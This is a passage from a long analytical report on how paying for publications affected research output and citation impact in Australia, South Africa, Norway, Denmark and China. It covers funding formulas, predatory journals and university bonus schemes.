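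Citations also take time to accumulate. If an academic responded to the 1995 formula by starting a quick study that year and published it in 1997, five years of citations would run to about 2001. The data in Butler's 2001 book stop in 1999, so her series could capture only the beginning of any effect on citations, which is the best reason to prefer the longer series in the re-analysis. The delay matters less for paper counts, since a paper counts in the year it appears.

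The formula may still have weakened Australia's position relative to other countries. Butler found that the gap between Australia and the country in ninth place was still widening after 1993. A surge of papers in little-cited journals may have contributed to that, or prevented a recovery. Either effect would be consistent with the finding that Australia's average impact increased, because other countries' averages could have risen faster. But no one has separated the widening after 1993 from the decline already under way.

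Butler was cautious at first, suggesting in 2001 that relative impact "may have been adversely affected" by the push to fund research on output, as Lab Online reported. A year later, drawing on Butler's letter to *Nature*, O'Neill wrote that Butler thought the 1995 change would entirely predictably lower the quality of publications. Butler's broader explanation, a growing culture of evaluation, could in principle apply as far back as the late 1980s. If that culture was the true cause, the national formula was one expression of it and did not start the decline.

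### Other explanations for the fall

The Australian Academy of Science investigated the decline while it was still recent. Grigg wrote its 1996 discussion paper, with Butler advising on the publication data. The paper tested six groups of hypotheses, which did not include the publication formula.

The Academy thought the most likely cause was that younger Australian researchers had lost touch with leading colleagues abroad. The number of academics who had earned both their first degree and their doctorate in Australia had risen by 142% since the 1970s. Australia's share of abstracts at international conferences was small and shrinking, and a smaller proportion of its international collaborations involved the United States or Britain. This evidence is suggestive at best. The university system had also grown a great deal since the 1970s, so a large rise in the number of home-trained academics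 doesn't necessarily mean their proportion changed.

Research funding was also tight. Pockley's *Australian Budget Squeezes Science* reported that scientists were preparing for less government funding of basic research after the 1987 election. The government then provided about 80% of the research community's support. Grigg found that spending per researcher hardly changed in real terms between 1981 and 1990, while the cost of doing research rose. In chemistry, for example, equipment prices increased by about a third in real terms between 1977 and 1987, and the cost of journals more than doubled. The timing of these funding pressures fits the fall in rank better than the timing of the publication formula does, but Grigg had no comparable figures for other countries, whose researchers may have faced the same rising costs.

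A shift from basic to applied research explains the fall in citation impact less well. Grigg found such a shift in five broad fields between 1984 and 1988, but by 1992 all of them except chemistry had moved back towards basic research, and Australia's rank was still falling.

The evidence on the best papers was mixed. The proportion of Australia's papers that were very highly cited had not fallen, and the country had increased its share of the world's review articles, which attract more citations than any other type of article. Grigg looked closely at six declining fields and found that chemistry, physics and immunology had lost ground in the top journals, but physiology, neuroscience and pharmacology had not. This pattern does not support the idea that a single pressure was pushing all academics towards weaker journals before 1993.

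Grigg cites a government study by the Bureau of Industry Economics that found similar falls in citation share in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, none of which had Australia's formula. But Australia stood out because its decline affected so many fields, so there may have been a local cause in addition to whatever the four countries had in common.

Another possible explanation is the new universities created by the 1988 reform. In Butler's figures for individual universities, nine of them published at least 100 papers each in 1988–92, for a total of about 2,300, or 6% of all university papers. Even if nobody had cited those papers, they could have lowered the average for all universities by only about 6%. By 1996–2000 the nine had about 7,600 papers, or 13% of the total. If their papers received half as many citations on average as those of the older universities, their growth would have lowered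 the overall average by roughly 3% between the two periods. These figures count a paper written jointly by two universities twice, but that is unlikely to change the conclusion that the new universities could have contributed to a fall in impact without being its main cause.

The reform could still have mattered in ways these figures don't measure, for example by leaving staff at the older universities with more teaching and administration.

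Finally, a national decline can come from the way researchers count papers. In the 1980s there was a similar debate about British science. Loet Leydesdorff, who responded to the Australian dispute with a letter called *The positive side of discursive disagreements in the social sciences* (2017), argued that the British decline had been an illusion with two causes. Fractional counting gave Britain less credit for each paper as its scientists collaborated more with foreigners, and a fixed list of journals left out new areas of research. *The continuation of "the decline of UK science"*, a message to a mailing list for specialists in publication statistics, reports that the decline disappears when the list of journals can change over time.

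Australian scientists were collaborating more with foreigners, so the choice of counting method could affect Australia's figures too. A changing list of journals can also distort the results. If the database adds many minor journals in which a country publishes a great deal, the country's paper count rises and its average impact falls, even if its scientists work just as they did before. Butler's quartile study used comparison groups to guard against this error, but the international ranking has none.

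### Did the formula improve Australian research?

Van den Besselaar and colleagues reject Butler's claim and argue that any effect of output-based funding on quality was positive. Their argument needs at least as much evidence as the claim that the effect was negative. A rise in impact after the formula began does not establish that the formula caused it, and neither would a fall.

The longer series helps with the delay in citations but makes it harder to rule out other causes. After 2000, the government greatly increased the sum it distributed by formula, and from 2010 it used ratings of research quality to adjust some of its funding. An improvement measured over this period could come from any of these changes, or from research budgets. In *Making academics compete for funding does not lead to better science*, two of the three critics, Sandström and van den Besselaar, attribute nearly 70%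 of the variation between countries in highly cited research to differences in overall funding. On that evidence, nobody should credit the formula with Australia's improvement before allowing for changes in the country's research spending.

Denmark also recovered from a low point in the 1980s. Its research output and citation impact declined during that decade and then improved for two decades, according to a study by Aagaard and Schneider that Purnell describes. Aagaard and Schneider could connect the timing with a major change in how the government spent research money, but found the precise relationship too complicated to establish.

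Traag raises a further difficulty, which researchers have rarely discussed. Scientists tend to cite work from their own country, so a country that publishes more papers may receive more citations per paper without doing better research. Suppose the average Australian paper receives five citations, one of them from another Australian paper. If Australian output grows by 25% and each Australian paper is as likely as before to cite any other, the average paper will receive 1.25 citations from Australian papers and 5.25 in total, a rise of 5% with no change in quality. The size of this effect in Australia is unknown, but it would make a policy that increased volume look better than it was.

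A similar dispute followed over Norway. In *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017) objected to the conclusion that Norway's weighted count had worked better than Australia's undifferentiated one.

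## South Africa: a fixed subsidy for every accredited paper

South Africa still pays its universities by the number of papers they publish. As in the old Australian formula, an article earns the same amount in any eligible journal. The payment is roughly R100,000 (a little over US$5,000). Critics blame the subsidy for many weak papers and for the spread of predatory journals, which charge authors a fee and do little or no real review. The growth in output is well documented, but there is much less evidence that the subsidy lowered the impact of South African research.

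### What earns the subsidy

The current rules are in the Department of Higher Education and Training's *Research Outputs Policy, 2015*, which took effect in 2016 and replaced a 2003 policy. An article in an approved journal or a chapter in a scholarly book earns one unit, and a paper in conference proceedings earns at most half a unit. A book earns between 2 and 10 units depending on its length, whereas the earlier policy, reproduced in Acts Online's *Allocation of units*, allowed no more than 5. Every publication must have passed peer review. Textbooks, theses, book reviews and letters to editors earn nothing.

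Each university receives a fraction of the unit equal to its share of the authors. If a paper has two authors at the University of Cape Town, one at Stellenbosch and one at Oxford, Cape Town gets 0.5 units and Stellenbosch gets 0.25. Nobody gets the remaining 0.25, because only South African public universities can claim.

Most journals qualify because they appear in an international index that the department recognises. A South African journal outside those indexes can apply directly to the department. It needs a peer review process, three years of uninterrupted publication, and an editorial board with more than two-thirds of its members from beyond a single institution. At least 75% of its contributions must come from multiple institutions.

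Until recently, universities had to check several separate lists, and some claimed subsidies for articles in journals that were on none of them or that an index had already removed over questionable practices. In April 2026 the department introduced a single master list of more than 49,000 titles, which it announced in *ZAPublication Monitor and the Journal Finder* (2026). For articles published in 2026, eligibility depends only on this list. *ZA Publications Monitor*, run by CREST, a research centre at Stellenbosch University, hosts the list and gives its sources, which include the Web of Science, its competitor Scopus and the Directory of Open Access Journals. A South African journal that has applied for accreditation and failed is ineligible even if one of these sources includes it.

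The rest of the 2015 policy remains in force. The department has also suspended its list of accredited conferences until it has stricter criteria, according to the University of Cape Town's research office.

### What a unit is worth, and to whom

Durban University of Technology's *Research Publishing Expectations* (2024) put the value of a unit at about R100,000. Researchers were using the same round figure in 2017, so inflation has probably reduced the payment's real value since then. It is still a large sum for a university. South African academics produced an average of 1.24 units each in 2024, according to Unisa, the national distance-learning university. At R100,000 a unit, that is R124,000 per academic.

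The department pays universities, not authors. In its 2015 policy, it cautioned universities against rewarding authors directly because this was "promoting perverse behaviour in some cases". But each university decides how to use the money, as the University of Cape Town's *DHET publication count* explains, so authors have no standard share. In one faculty of the University of Pretoria, some departments keep the money in a common pool, some transfer it to the research accounts of the staff who earned it, and others split it between the two. Some universities pay researchers through their personal bank accounts, according to Research Professional News' *Education scholars call for overhaul of South Africa's 'pay-for-papers' policies*. An author's personal reward can therefore range from nothing to a substantial cash bonus.

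### The growth in output

Universities' output rose from 7,230 units in 2005 to 21,019 in 2019, or 7.9% a year, according to the Department of Higher Education and Training's *Report on the Evaluation of the 2019 Universities Research Output* (2024). By 2024 it had reached about 26,000 units, calculated from the University of Johannesburg's *UJ extends four-year reign as South Africa's top research producer* (2026), which reports that university's output as 3,513 units, or 13.52% of the national total. Some of the growth after 2016 reflects the higher rate for books rather than additional work.

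Writers who claim that citations fell as output grew usually cite Pillay (2013), *Subject and discipline-specific publication trends in South African medical research, 1996–2011*, which covers only medicine. Using SCImago, a website that compiles Scopus data by country, Pillay found that South Africa's annual number of medical publications almost quadrupled between 1996 and 2010. The rise was noticeably sharper after 2004, which Pillay thought was most probably due to a new funding formula introduced that year. Meanwhile, citations per document declined steadily.

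A decline of this kind is almost inevitable because, when Pillay submitted the article in late 2012, papers from 1996 had been collecting citations for sixteen years and papers from 2010 for only about two. Pillay did not compare the trend with the world average, and the decline began well before the 2004 formula. These data therefore can't show whether the average impact of South African medical research fell, or whether the subsidy caused any fall.

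### Does the formula penalise highly cited papers?

Harley, Huysamen and colleagues (2016), in *Does the DHET research output subsidy model penalise high-citation publication?*, studied 812 articles that the University of Cape Town's health sciences faculty published in 2011. For each article, they compared the share of a unit that the university earned with the citations the article had received by December 2015. Articles that earned more subsidy tended to have fewer citations. The correlation was −0.247 for citation counts and −0.192 for citations adjusted for field, year and type of publication. Both correlations are weak, with the subsidy share accounting for about 6% of the variation in citation counts and less than 4% in the adjusted measure.

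The likely explanation is co-authorship. Outside authors reduce the university's share of the unit, and articles with many outside authors tend to receive more citations. The formula therefore tends to pay a university less for more-cited papers. This correlation would appear even if the researchers had never heard of the subsidy, so it does not show that the payment caused anyone to write a less-cited paper.

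Harley and colleagues compared articles and did not measure researchers' productivity. *Does Monetary Support Increase Citation Impact of Scholarly Papers?* misreads their result as a negative correlation between output and citations, which would suggest that more productive researchers have less impact. The university also does not pay the subsidy directly to its researchers, so the study was unlikely to show the effect of a personal bonus. On average, the articles received about twice as many citations as similar publications worldwide.

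The formula could lead a university to discourage outside collaboration. There was little sign of this at Cape Town, where 72.5% of the articles had a co-author from elsewhere. A 2014 government review nevertheless proposed dividing units among the South African authors only, so that a foreign co-author would not reduce a university's subsidy. The department did not adopt this proposal in its 2015 policy.

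### Papers in predatory journals

The best evidence of harm comes from *The extent of South African authored articles in predatory journals* (Mouton and Valentine, 2017). Mouton and Valentine checked 116,373 papers that universities had submitted for subsidy between 2005 and 2014 against a well-known list of suspected predatory journals kept by Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado. They found 4,245 South African papers in 57 journals on the list.

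Mouton and Valentine checked Beall's judgment of each journal by looking for signs such as false claims about its impact factor, editors who were dead or untraceable, and implausibly fast growth. They removed ten journals because they thought Beall was wrong or could not find enough evidence. The remaining journals had published 3,906 papers, or 3.4% of the total. Mouton and Valentine considered the evidence strong for 2,891 of these papers and weak for the other 1,015.

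| Papers in suspected predatory journals | 2005 | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 6 | 26 | 164 | 696 | 846 |
| Weak evidence | 14 | 74 | 132 | 233 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 100 | 296 | 929 | 918 |

Predatory publishing rose from 6 papers to 846 in the top row, the 140-fold increase that critics often cite. With such a small starting number, almost any real growth would look enormous. With the weaker cases included, the increase is 46-fold, and the total was no higher in 2014 than in 2012. The database averages about 11,600 papers a year, so even in 2014 the strong cases were probably no more than about 7% of the country's output.

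The method also exaggerates the growth somewhat, because Mouton and Valentine treated a journal's rapid expansion as persuasive evidence that it was predatory. Some of the journals barely existed at the start of the period. The *African Journal of Business Management* began publishing in 2007, so South African authors could not have published there in 2005, however strong their incentives. It grew from 243 pages in 2007 to 13,579 in 2011.

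Mouton and Valentine estimated that universities had received between R100 million and R300 million for these papers, at about R100,000 each. The lower figure matches the weak cases alone, and the higher figure matches the strong cases alone. The two groups together would come to about R390 million, minus the subsidy that universities did not receive for outside co-authors' shares.

All of these journals were on lists the department had approved, so the universities broke no rule by claiming for them. Most were listed in the International Bibliography of the Social Sciences (IBSS), an index that did not use citation data to select journals. This may be why 85% of the strong cases were in the social sciences, humanities, economics and management. CREST does not name IBSS among the sources of the new master list. The new list addresses this weakness, although nobody has yet measured its effect.

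### Did the subsidy cause the growth?

Mouton and Valentine call the subsidy the major driver of the increase in publications since 2005. This is plausible, given the size of the payment, but difficult to test. The policy covers every public university, so there is no similar university outside the scheme to compare them with. None of these studies compares universities with hospitals or government laboratories instead, as Butler did in Australia. The 2004 formula also followed an earlier subsidy formula, in use since 1987, so it changed an existing incentive.

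Another difficulty is that the national count can rise without any additional research when databases add journals. Papers in those journals can also begin to earn subsidy if the department recognises the index.

Kahn (2011) argued in *A bibliometric analysis of South Africa's scientific outputs* that collaboration best explained the rise in volume. Shared papers can inflate a whole count, but this explanation works less well for the department's figures, which use fractional counting. Output in these fractional units still nearly tripled between 2005 and 2019, which suggests that most of the growth did not come from how shared papers were counted.

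The subsidy alone cannot explain who published in predatory journals. Strong cases of predatory publishing made up 0.3% of papers at the University of Cape Town but 16% at Walter Sisulu University, although both universities earned the same subsidy per unit. Differences in subject mix, library support and internal rewards could all contribute. A study comparing universities that pay authors with those that do not, before and after they adopted their rules, would be much more informative than the national trend.

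Many authors may also have been deceived into publishing in predatory journals. De Jager, de Kock and van der Spuy (2017), in *Do not feed the predators*, collected 728 articles that South Africans had published in popular predatory journals in economics and management between 2013 and mid-2016. Most of these researchers had published in the journals only once, which suggests that they thought the journals were legitimate, since someone deliberately collecting subsidies would have good reason to publish there again.

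### Rent-seeking and the case for the subsidy

Muller's *Academics as rent seekers* (2017), which *Does Monetary Support Increase Citation Impact of Scholarly Papers?* summarises, offers the most developed theoretical criticism. Economists use "rent-seeking" to mean effort spent capturing existing money without creating anything of value. An academic who receives the full R100,000 for each paper would earn R250 an hour for a careful study that takes 400 hours, but R1,000 an hour for a slight one that takes 100 hours and goes to an undemanding journal. Muller concludes that appeals to integrity will not work when the system rewards the opposite behaviour, and that only material penalties are likely to counteract it.

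The department has relied partly on appeals, and its policy urges universities to focus on quality rather than on collecting as much subsidy as possible. It can also deduct units from a university that persistently makes incorrect claims, but a claim for a trivial paper counts as correct if the journal is accredited. The department has also found it difficult to penalize publishing in bad journals. According to Stellenbosch University's *Communiqué from the Department of Higher Education and Training (DHET)*, it refused subsidy for 2016 papers in journals it had listed as predatory or possibly predatory, then reversed its decision.

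Muller identifies what the subsidy makes profitable but does not show how many academics respond to it. Tomaselli's *Perverse Incentives and the Political Economy of South African Academic Journal Publishing* (2018) makes a similar case. It reports that some individuals corruptly agreed to publish in journals they knew were predatory, but describes this evidence as anecdotal. Hedding's *Payouts push professors towards predatory journals* (*Nature*, 2019) urged South Africa to stop paying academics by the paper. Universities could do that without changing the national formula, since the universities themselves pay the academics.

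The main argument for the subsidy is that universities need the money. The higher education minister, Manamela (2026), said that the block grant, which pays for salaries and laboratories, had grown by about 3.9% a year, well below inflation. A commentator in the Mail & Guardian, although critical of the subsidy, called publications an increasingly important source of income other than student fees. This is a reason to fund universities, but the government could distribute the same money in another way. The current method also encourages universities to poach productive academics from one another, as the same commentator pointed out, and poaching adds nothing to the country's research.

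A better defence of the equal rate is that it supports local journals. A paper in a South African journal with few international readers earns the author's university as much as one in *Nature*, so academics can write about local problems, or in local languages, without losing their university any subsidy. The 2014 review proposed paying more for papers in journals with higher impact factors, which would remove that protection. Tomaselli, who criticises the present subsidy, also objects to impact factors, arguing in *Humanities, Citations and Currency* that using them to judge research harms the humanities and African scholarship.

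## Norway and Denmark: points weighted by the standing of the journal

Norway linked university funding to publications in the mid-2000s, when Butler's findings from Australia were already well known. To avoid the same result, the designers of the Norwegian system paid more for papers in leading journals, which makes Norway the main example of a weighted count. Output then rose sharply, while the average impact of Norwegian papers stayed about the same. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to the payments or to the weighting.

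### How Norway awarded points

Norway introduced performance-based funding for higher education in 2002. The research part of the formula initially used doctoral degrees, external income and the number of tenured research staff. According to Sivertsen's *The Norwegian Model in Norway* (2018), neither the ministry nor the universities liked the staff measure, and both wanted a more direct measure of research. With Sivertsen as expert adviser, they developed an indicator that covered publications from 2004 onwards. The government first used it to distribute money in 2006.

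Committees of researchers sort journals, book series and book publishers into two levels. Level 1 contains every outlet that meets basic scholarly standards, such as independent peer review and authors from more than one institution. Level 2 contains the leading outlets in each field, which can together account for no more than 20% of the field's publications.

| Points | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
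| Journal article | 1 | 3 |
| Chapter or article in a book | 0.7 | 1 |
| Book | 5 | 8 |

Universities shared the points for a publication according to their numbers of authors. The government used the points to divide a fixed pool, about 2% of the sector's total funding, and raised the pool only in line with prices and wages. As in Australia, the money arrived late. Points for 2013 affected the budget for 2015, according to *Publication points and the Norwegian funding model*, a guide from the University of South-Eastern Norway.

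### One article, two counting rules

Suppose two researchers at the University of Oslo write an article with one colleague in Bergen and another in Tromsø. Until 2015, each university received the article's points multiplied by its share of the authors, so Oslo would have received half the points. Since then, the multiplier has been the square root of that share, which gives Oslo about 71%.

| | Share of authors | Level 1, old rule | Level 2, old rule | Level 2, new rule |
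|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| Bergen | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Tromsø | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5.12 |

Sivertsen put the value of a point at just under €3,000, so Oslo would earn a little less than €6,400 for the level 2 article under the new rule. An article written entirely at one university would earn it just under €3,000 at level 1 and just under €9,000 at level 2. These sums are large for a single paper and comparable to the South African subsidy, even though the pool was a small part of the sector's budget.

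The old rule favoured fields where people write alone. A humanities professor earned about two and a half times as many points as a professor of medicine, mainly because medical papers have many authors. Sivertsen tested alternatives on the publications of 14,441 active researchers and found that the square root made the fields comparable.

However, the new rule created a reason to add authors, as *The new Norwegian incentive system for publication* (2016) pointed out. Two universities might each have a single-author level 1 article, worth one point. If each author adds the other's name, each university receives √0.5, or about 0.71, points for each of the two articles. Each university's total rises from 1 point to 1.41 without any additional research, whereas under the old rule it would have stayed at 1.

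Awarding three points instead of one also protects only partly against weak papers. In the earlier South African example, a careful study took 400 hours and a slight one took 100. If only the careful study gets into a level 2 journal, it earns 0.75 points per 100 hours, while the slight one earns 1. The slight study still earns a third more per hour, though it would earn four times as much if every paper counted equally. Norway's weighting favours the careful study only if it takes less than three times as long as the slight one.

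### More papers, similar impact

The Norwegian Association of Higher Education Institutions commissioned a team at Aarhus University in Denmark to evaluate the indicator. *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues, 2014) combined publication and citation data with case studies of four institutions and surveys of researchers and managers. The team concluded that the indicator had probably increased the amount of research, but not its quality as measured by citations.

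Publication points rose by 82% between 2004 and 2012, from 8,327 to 15,189. The number of Norwegian papers in the Web of Science rose by 69%, which helps confirm the increase because that database does not depend on universities' reports to the ministry.

The full Danish report, *Evaluering af den norske publiceringsindikator* (2014), contains the citation data. Norwegian papers from 2010 received 8% more citations than the world average for their field and year. This relative citation rate had fluctuated since 2004 but never fell below its level in 2002 and 2003. The share of papers still uncited after four years declined. On average, the journals in which Norwegians published were cited about as often as the world average for their fields in 2000 and 7% more often in 2010.

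Norway published more papers and their average impact held steady, so total impact rose. The share of Norwegian papers that ranked among the world's most-cited tenth was also stable, so the number of highly cited papers must have risen too. This is good evidence against severe dilution or diversion.

The trend before 2004 makes the result less reassuring. Norway's average impact rose from a low level between 2000 and 2004, then levelled off. The indicator may have kept it from rising further. But the levelling off began before universities received any money for points, and improvement from a low starting point could have slowed anyway. The citation data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

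Aagaard and colleagues also looked for "salami slicing", dividing one study into several short papers. The average Norwegian article in the Web of Science grew from about 10 pages to 11 between 2000 and 2010, and the numbers of short and long articles grew at similar rates. Widespread slicing is therefore unlikely, although small-scale slicing would not show up in page counts. Collaboration between institutions increased, despite the concern that dividing points among authors would discourage it.

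### How much of the growth came from the indicator?

The number of Norwegian papers in the Web of Science was already growing before 2004. Between 2004 and 2011, spending on research in higher education rose by 37%, and the time academic staff spent on research rose by 45%.

Points per unit of research time rose by roughly 26% (1.82 ÷ 1.45 = 1.26), and papers in the Web of Science, measured on the same basis, by roughly 17%. These figures are slightly too high, because the output data run a year longer than the data on research time. The indicator may account for some of this growth, but some also reflects the earlier trend and anything else that made researchers more productive.

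The list of approved journals was growing too. By 2012, a quarter of journal articles were in level 1 journals that had not been on the 2005 list. Researchers might have published some of these articles in the same journals even without earning points. But articles in the original level 1 journals increased by 42% and those in the original level 2 journals by 52%, so the longer list cannot explain all the growth.

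Comparing Norway with other countries provides only limited evidence of its indicator's effect. Denmark's papers in the Web of Science increased by about 45% between 2004 and 2012, compared with about 70% in Norway. Denmark had no publication indicator for the first five of those years, but it increased its research staff even more than Norway did, and then introduced its own indicator. Aagaard and colleagues considered the Nordic data too imprecise to estimate the effect of Norway's indicator this way.

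### Who wrote the additional papers?

According to the English summary of the evaluation, the number of researchers who published in a given year almost tripled between 2004 and 2012, while average points per publishing researcher fell by 9%. These figures imply that total points rose by about 150%, far more than the official 82%. The detailed tables in the Danish report suggest a reason for the discrepancy.

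| | 2004 | 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with at least one publication | 4,396 | 12,058 | +174% |
| Average points per publishing researcher | 1.28 | 1.17 | −9% |
| Points implied by multiplying the two | 5,627 | 14,108 | +151% |
| Official total | 8,327 | 15,189 | +82% |
| Implied points as a share of the official total | 68% | 93% | |

The records of individual researchers account for only about two-thirds of the official points in 2004 but nearly all of them in 2012, most likely because the early records left out many people who had published. Aagaard and colleagues warn that the 2004 publication data are probably incomplete, though they still report the near-tripling as a finding. The number of publishing researchers also jumped by 42%, from 7,312 in 2009 to 10,394 in 2010, which looks more like a change in record-keeping than in behaviour.

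If the 2004 records had been as complete as those of 2012, and the missing researchers had earned the same average number of points, the 2004 records would have listed about 6,000 publishing researchers. The number would then have doubled rather than tripled. That is still much faster than the 21% growth in research staff between 2005 and 2012.

The individual records only weakly support the evaluation's conclusion that the indicator had its greatest effect on people who had previously published little. They show growth at every level of activity, and the number of researchers with four or more publications a year rose faster (225%) than the number with just one (157%). Some of that is due to co-authorship.

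The evidence is better at the level of institutions. The share of points earned by Norway's four oldest universities fell from about 79% to 68%, which suggests that growth was fastest in places with less of a research tradition. Managers and researchers also reported that the indicator mattered most in units that had not previously given priority to academic publishing. This kind of growth is less likely to harm good research, because the additional papers come largely from people who previously wrote few. It may instead reduce the time they spend on teaching, which citation data don't measure.

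### The comparison with Australia

Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), who had all worked on the 2014 evaluation, compared Norway's experience with Australia's in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* They found that Norwegian output rose, citation impact remained stable, and there was no sign that researchers had deliberately moved to the least-cited journals. They concluded that Norway's weighted count had led to a different outcome from Australia's undifferentiated one, and noted that several European countries were adopting the Norwegian model.

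Van den Besselaar and Sandström objected in the same journal, *Research Evaluation*, the following year. They argued that the conclusion that the Norwegian model performed better was incorrect because the article's evidence contradicted it. The original authors responded with a one-page *Reply to van den Besselaar and Sandström* (2017).

The comparison depends heavily on the disputed Australian evidence. If Australia's citations per paper rose after its formula began, as the 2017 re-analysis found, Norway's stable average was not a better result.

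The contrast between Norway and Australia is more convincing for the choice of journal. Australian universities' share of world papers grew fastest in the least-cited quartile, while Norwegian papers appeared in journals of slightly higher average standing than before. The split of Norwegian publications between the two levels also stayed roughly the same. But the committees revise the levels every year, so this stability does not reflect behaviour alone. By 2012, 8% of articles were in journals that the committees had promoted to level 2, and 4% were in journals they had demoted.

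It is also uncertain whether the weighting kept Norwegian researchers out of weaker journals. In the evaluation's survey, only about 20% said a journal's level was important in deciding where to publish. They cared more about how visible the work would be to other researchers and about the journal's status in their field. Level 2 journals tend to offer both, so many authors would probably have preferred them even without the extra points. Norway had no group of universities where publications were counted without regard to journal level, which would be the natural comparison for testing the weighting. The two countries also introduced their formulas about a decade apart, and Norway did so while expanding its research staff.

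Norway paid for publications for years and produced many more of them while maintaining its citations per paper, so paying for papers does not inevitably lower their average impact.

### Why output kept rising as a point lost value

Because the pool of money was fixed, an 82% rise in the number of points would cut the value of each point by about 45%. If researchers were responding mainly to the money paid per paper, growth should have slowed, but Aagaard and colleagues found that it stayed fairly steady.

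Universities still had a financial reason to increase their points, since one whose points stayed level would have received about 45% less from the pool. This could explain why university leaders kept encouraging publication, but it does not explain why an individual researcher would respond.

Status and monitoring are more plausible explanations at that level. The evaluation found that the financial incentive usually weakened as it passed down through an institution, while the overall pressure on researchers remained quite strong. Managers tracked individuals' points, set targets for them and published comparisons. The indicator's designers had warned against using it to judge individual researchers, but its simplicity made that easy. Sivertsen observed that researchers focused far more on publication points than on parts of the funding system that involved more money, perhaps because they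 could influence the points directly.

Alternatively, new staff and existing trends may have caused most of the growth, in which case output would have kept rising whatever a point was worth. Very few researchers in the survey thought the indicator had affected how much they published. People may underestimate how incentives affect them, and the survey's response rate was only 34%, but these answers are a reason not to attribute all the unexplained growth to the indicator. The falling value of a point is strong evidence against a simple response to money, but weaker evidence that status and monitoring drove the growth instead.

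### Denmark's version

Denmark introduced its own version of the Norwegian indicator in 2009 and began using it to distribute money in 2010. It kept the two levels but gave each of four broad research areas a separate pool of money, so a point was worth more in some areas than in others. An author's share of a paper could not fall below a tenth, and papers written with other institutions earned a bonus. The indicator also covered patents and higher doctoral dissertations. Denmark later added a third level for journals, worth five points per article.

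The purpose of the Danish indicator was less clear. Schneider notes in *Publications or Citations* that Norway had wanted more international research, whereas Denmark had no such goal and already ranked among the world's leaders in citation impact. The Technical University of Denmark, which had the highest impact of any Danish university, complained that the indicator rewarded quantity and that the university would do better under a formula based on citations. Schneider tested this complaint with science and technology publications from 2009 and found that the university would have gained more from citations, but that it also gained more than any other university from the publication count.

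While the value of a Norwegian point fell, the value of a Danish point rose about tenfold, from roughly €200 in 2010 to €2,000 in 2014, as the government distributed more money by formula. The indicator determined about 1% of universities' core funding in 2010 and about 6% in 2018. Universities did not know in advance how much money would depend on the indicator each year, which made it difficult to respond to the value of a point.

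Denmark's output of papers in the Web of Science had already begun to grow faster in 2009, before a point was worth much, and Norway's output kept growing as points lost value. Neither pattern suggests that researchers were responding closely to the size of the payment. The number of Danish journal articles that earned points rose steadily from 12,773 in 2009 to 20,643 in 2019, but growth in research staff could account for much of the increase, and the number of authors per paper was also rising.

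There are clearer signs that Danish researchers changed where they published. In the natural sciences and technology, the share of journal articles in higher-level journals rose by about 10 percentage points between 2009 and 2019, to 48%. The social sciences followed a few years later and reached 50%. Social scientists also published relatively more journal articles and fewer books and book chapters. In the health sciences, the share hardly changed. Medical researchers already paid close attention to journal rankings, so the indicator may have given them little new reason to change.

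Part of the shift may come from changes to the lists, since the proportion of journals in the higher levels rose from 12.8% to 16.1%. There was also no comparison group. Some heads of department, though, did tell their researchers to earn at least two points a year.

Denmark closed the indicator in December 2021, after a new political agreement on how to distribute core research funding. Bennike and Melchiorsen (2022), in *Development of New Research Indicator at Aalborg University*, report that their university set up a committee to prepare a local replacement.

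### Norway stops paying for points

Norway removed publication points from the funding of universities and university colleges in 2025. The budget used results from two years earlier, so points for 2023 were the first to bring in no funding, according to *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024), a notice from Kanalregisteret, the national register of publication outlets. The government still requires universities to report their publications because it considers the information valuable. Points remain part of the funding formulas for independent research institutes and hospitals.

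Ending universities' payments for points offers a better natural experiment than introducing them did, because researchers can compare universities with institutes and hospitals, which are still paid for points. The reporting system still covers all three. If money was the main reason for publishing more, universities' output should fall relative to that of the other two groups. If status and monitoring mattered more, universities' output should change little as long as managers keep counting points. Any effect would take time to appear.

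## China: cash bonuses for papers and the 2020 ban

Norway's payments went to universities, but Chinese universities paid authors directly, and some bonuses exceeded a year's salary. If cash changes how much researchers publish, the effect should be easiest to see in China. In February 2020 the Chinese government told universities to stop paying, which allows a second test.

### What universities paid

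After Nanjing University's physicists began receiving bonuses, the university published more Web of Science papers than any other in China for seven years in a row, and other universities copied its policy. Quan and colleagues collected 168 bonus policies for natural science, engineering and medicine, issued by 100 universities between 1999 and 2016. Many such policies were internal documents, and some universities kept theirs secret from competitors, so the researchers used what they could find, mostly on university websites. Their sample represents the elite universities well, but its ordinary universities published about twice as many international papers as the average ordinary university.

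Under the 168 policies, the bonus for a single paper ranged from US$30 to US$165,000. Papers in Chinese journals outside the Web of Science earned almost nothing. In 118 of the policies, only the first author could claim the bonus, so adding colleagues to a paper did not bring in more money, whereas it could in Norway.

Only 31 policies paid the same amount for every indexed paper. The amount depended on the journal's impact factor, a measure of its average citations per paper, in 49 policies, and on the paper's own citations in 15. The most common method, used in 99 policies, was a journal ranking from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. (Some policies combined methods.) The ranking divides the journals in each field into four unequal groups, which the academy calls quartiles. The first contains only the top 5% of journals, and the last contains the bottom half.

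Quan and colleagues compared policies by calculating what each would pay for a paper in the same few journals. The table gives average payments to a first author, in US dollars. "Elite" means the 39 universities in Project 985, a government programme to build world-class universities, and "ordinary" means the 1,124 in neither that programme nor the larger Project 211.

| Journal | All, 2008 | All, 2016 | Elite, 2016 | Ordinary, 2016 |
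|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | 26,212 | 43,783 | 38,846 | 63,187 |
| *PNAS* | 3,156 | 3,513 | 2,704 | 5,488 |
| *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology* | 1,737 | 2,488 | 1,465 | 3,902 |
| *PLOS ONE* | 1,096 | 984 | 401 | 1,661 |
| *LIBRI* (a little-cited library science journal) | 650 | 484 | 216 | 642 |

Payments rose for the most prestigious journals and fell for the least cited. Zhejiang University raised its bonus for a *Nature* or *Science* paper from US$6,000 in 2002 to US$45,000 in 2015, and by 2010 it had stopped paying for papers in the journal *LIBRI*. Ordinary universities paid more than elite ones for every journal in the table, despite having much smaller budgets. Quan and colleagues think the ordinary universities had a greater need for papers of every kind.

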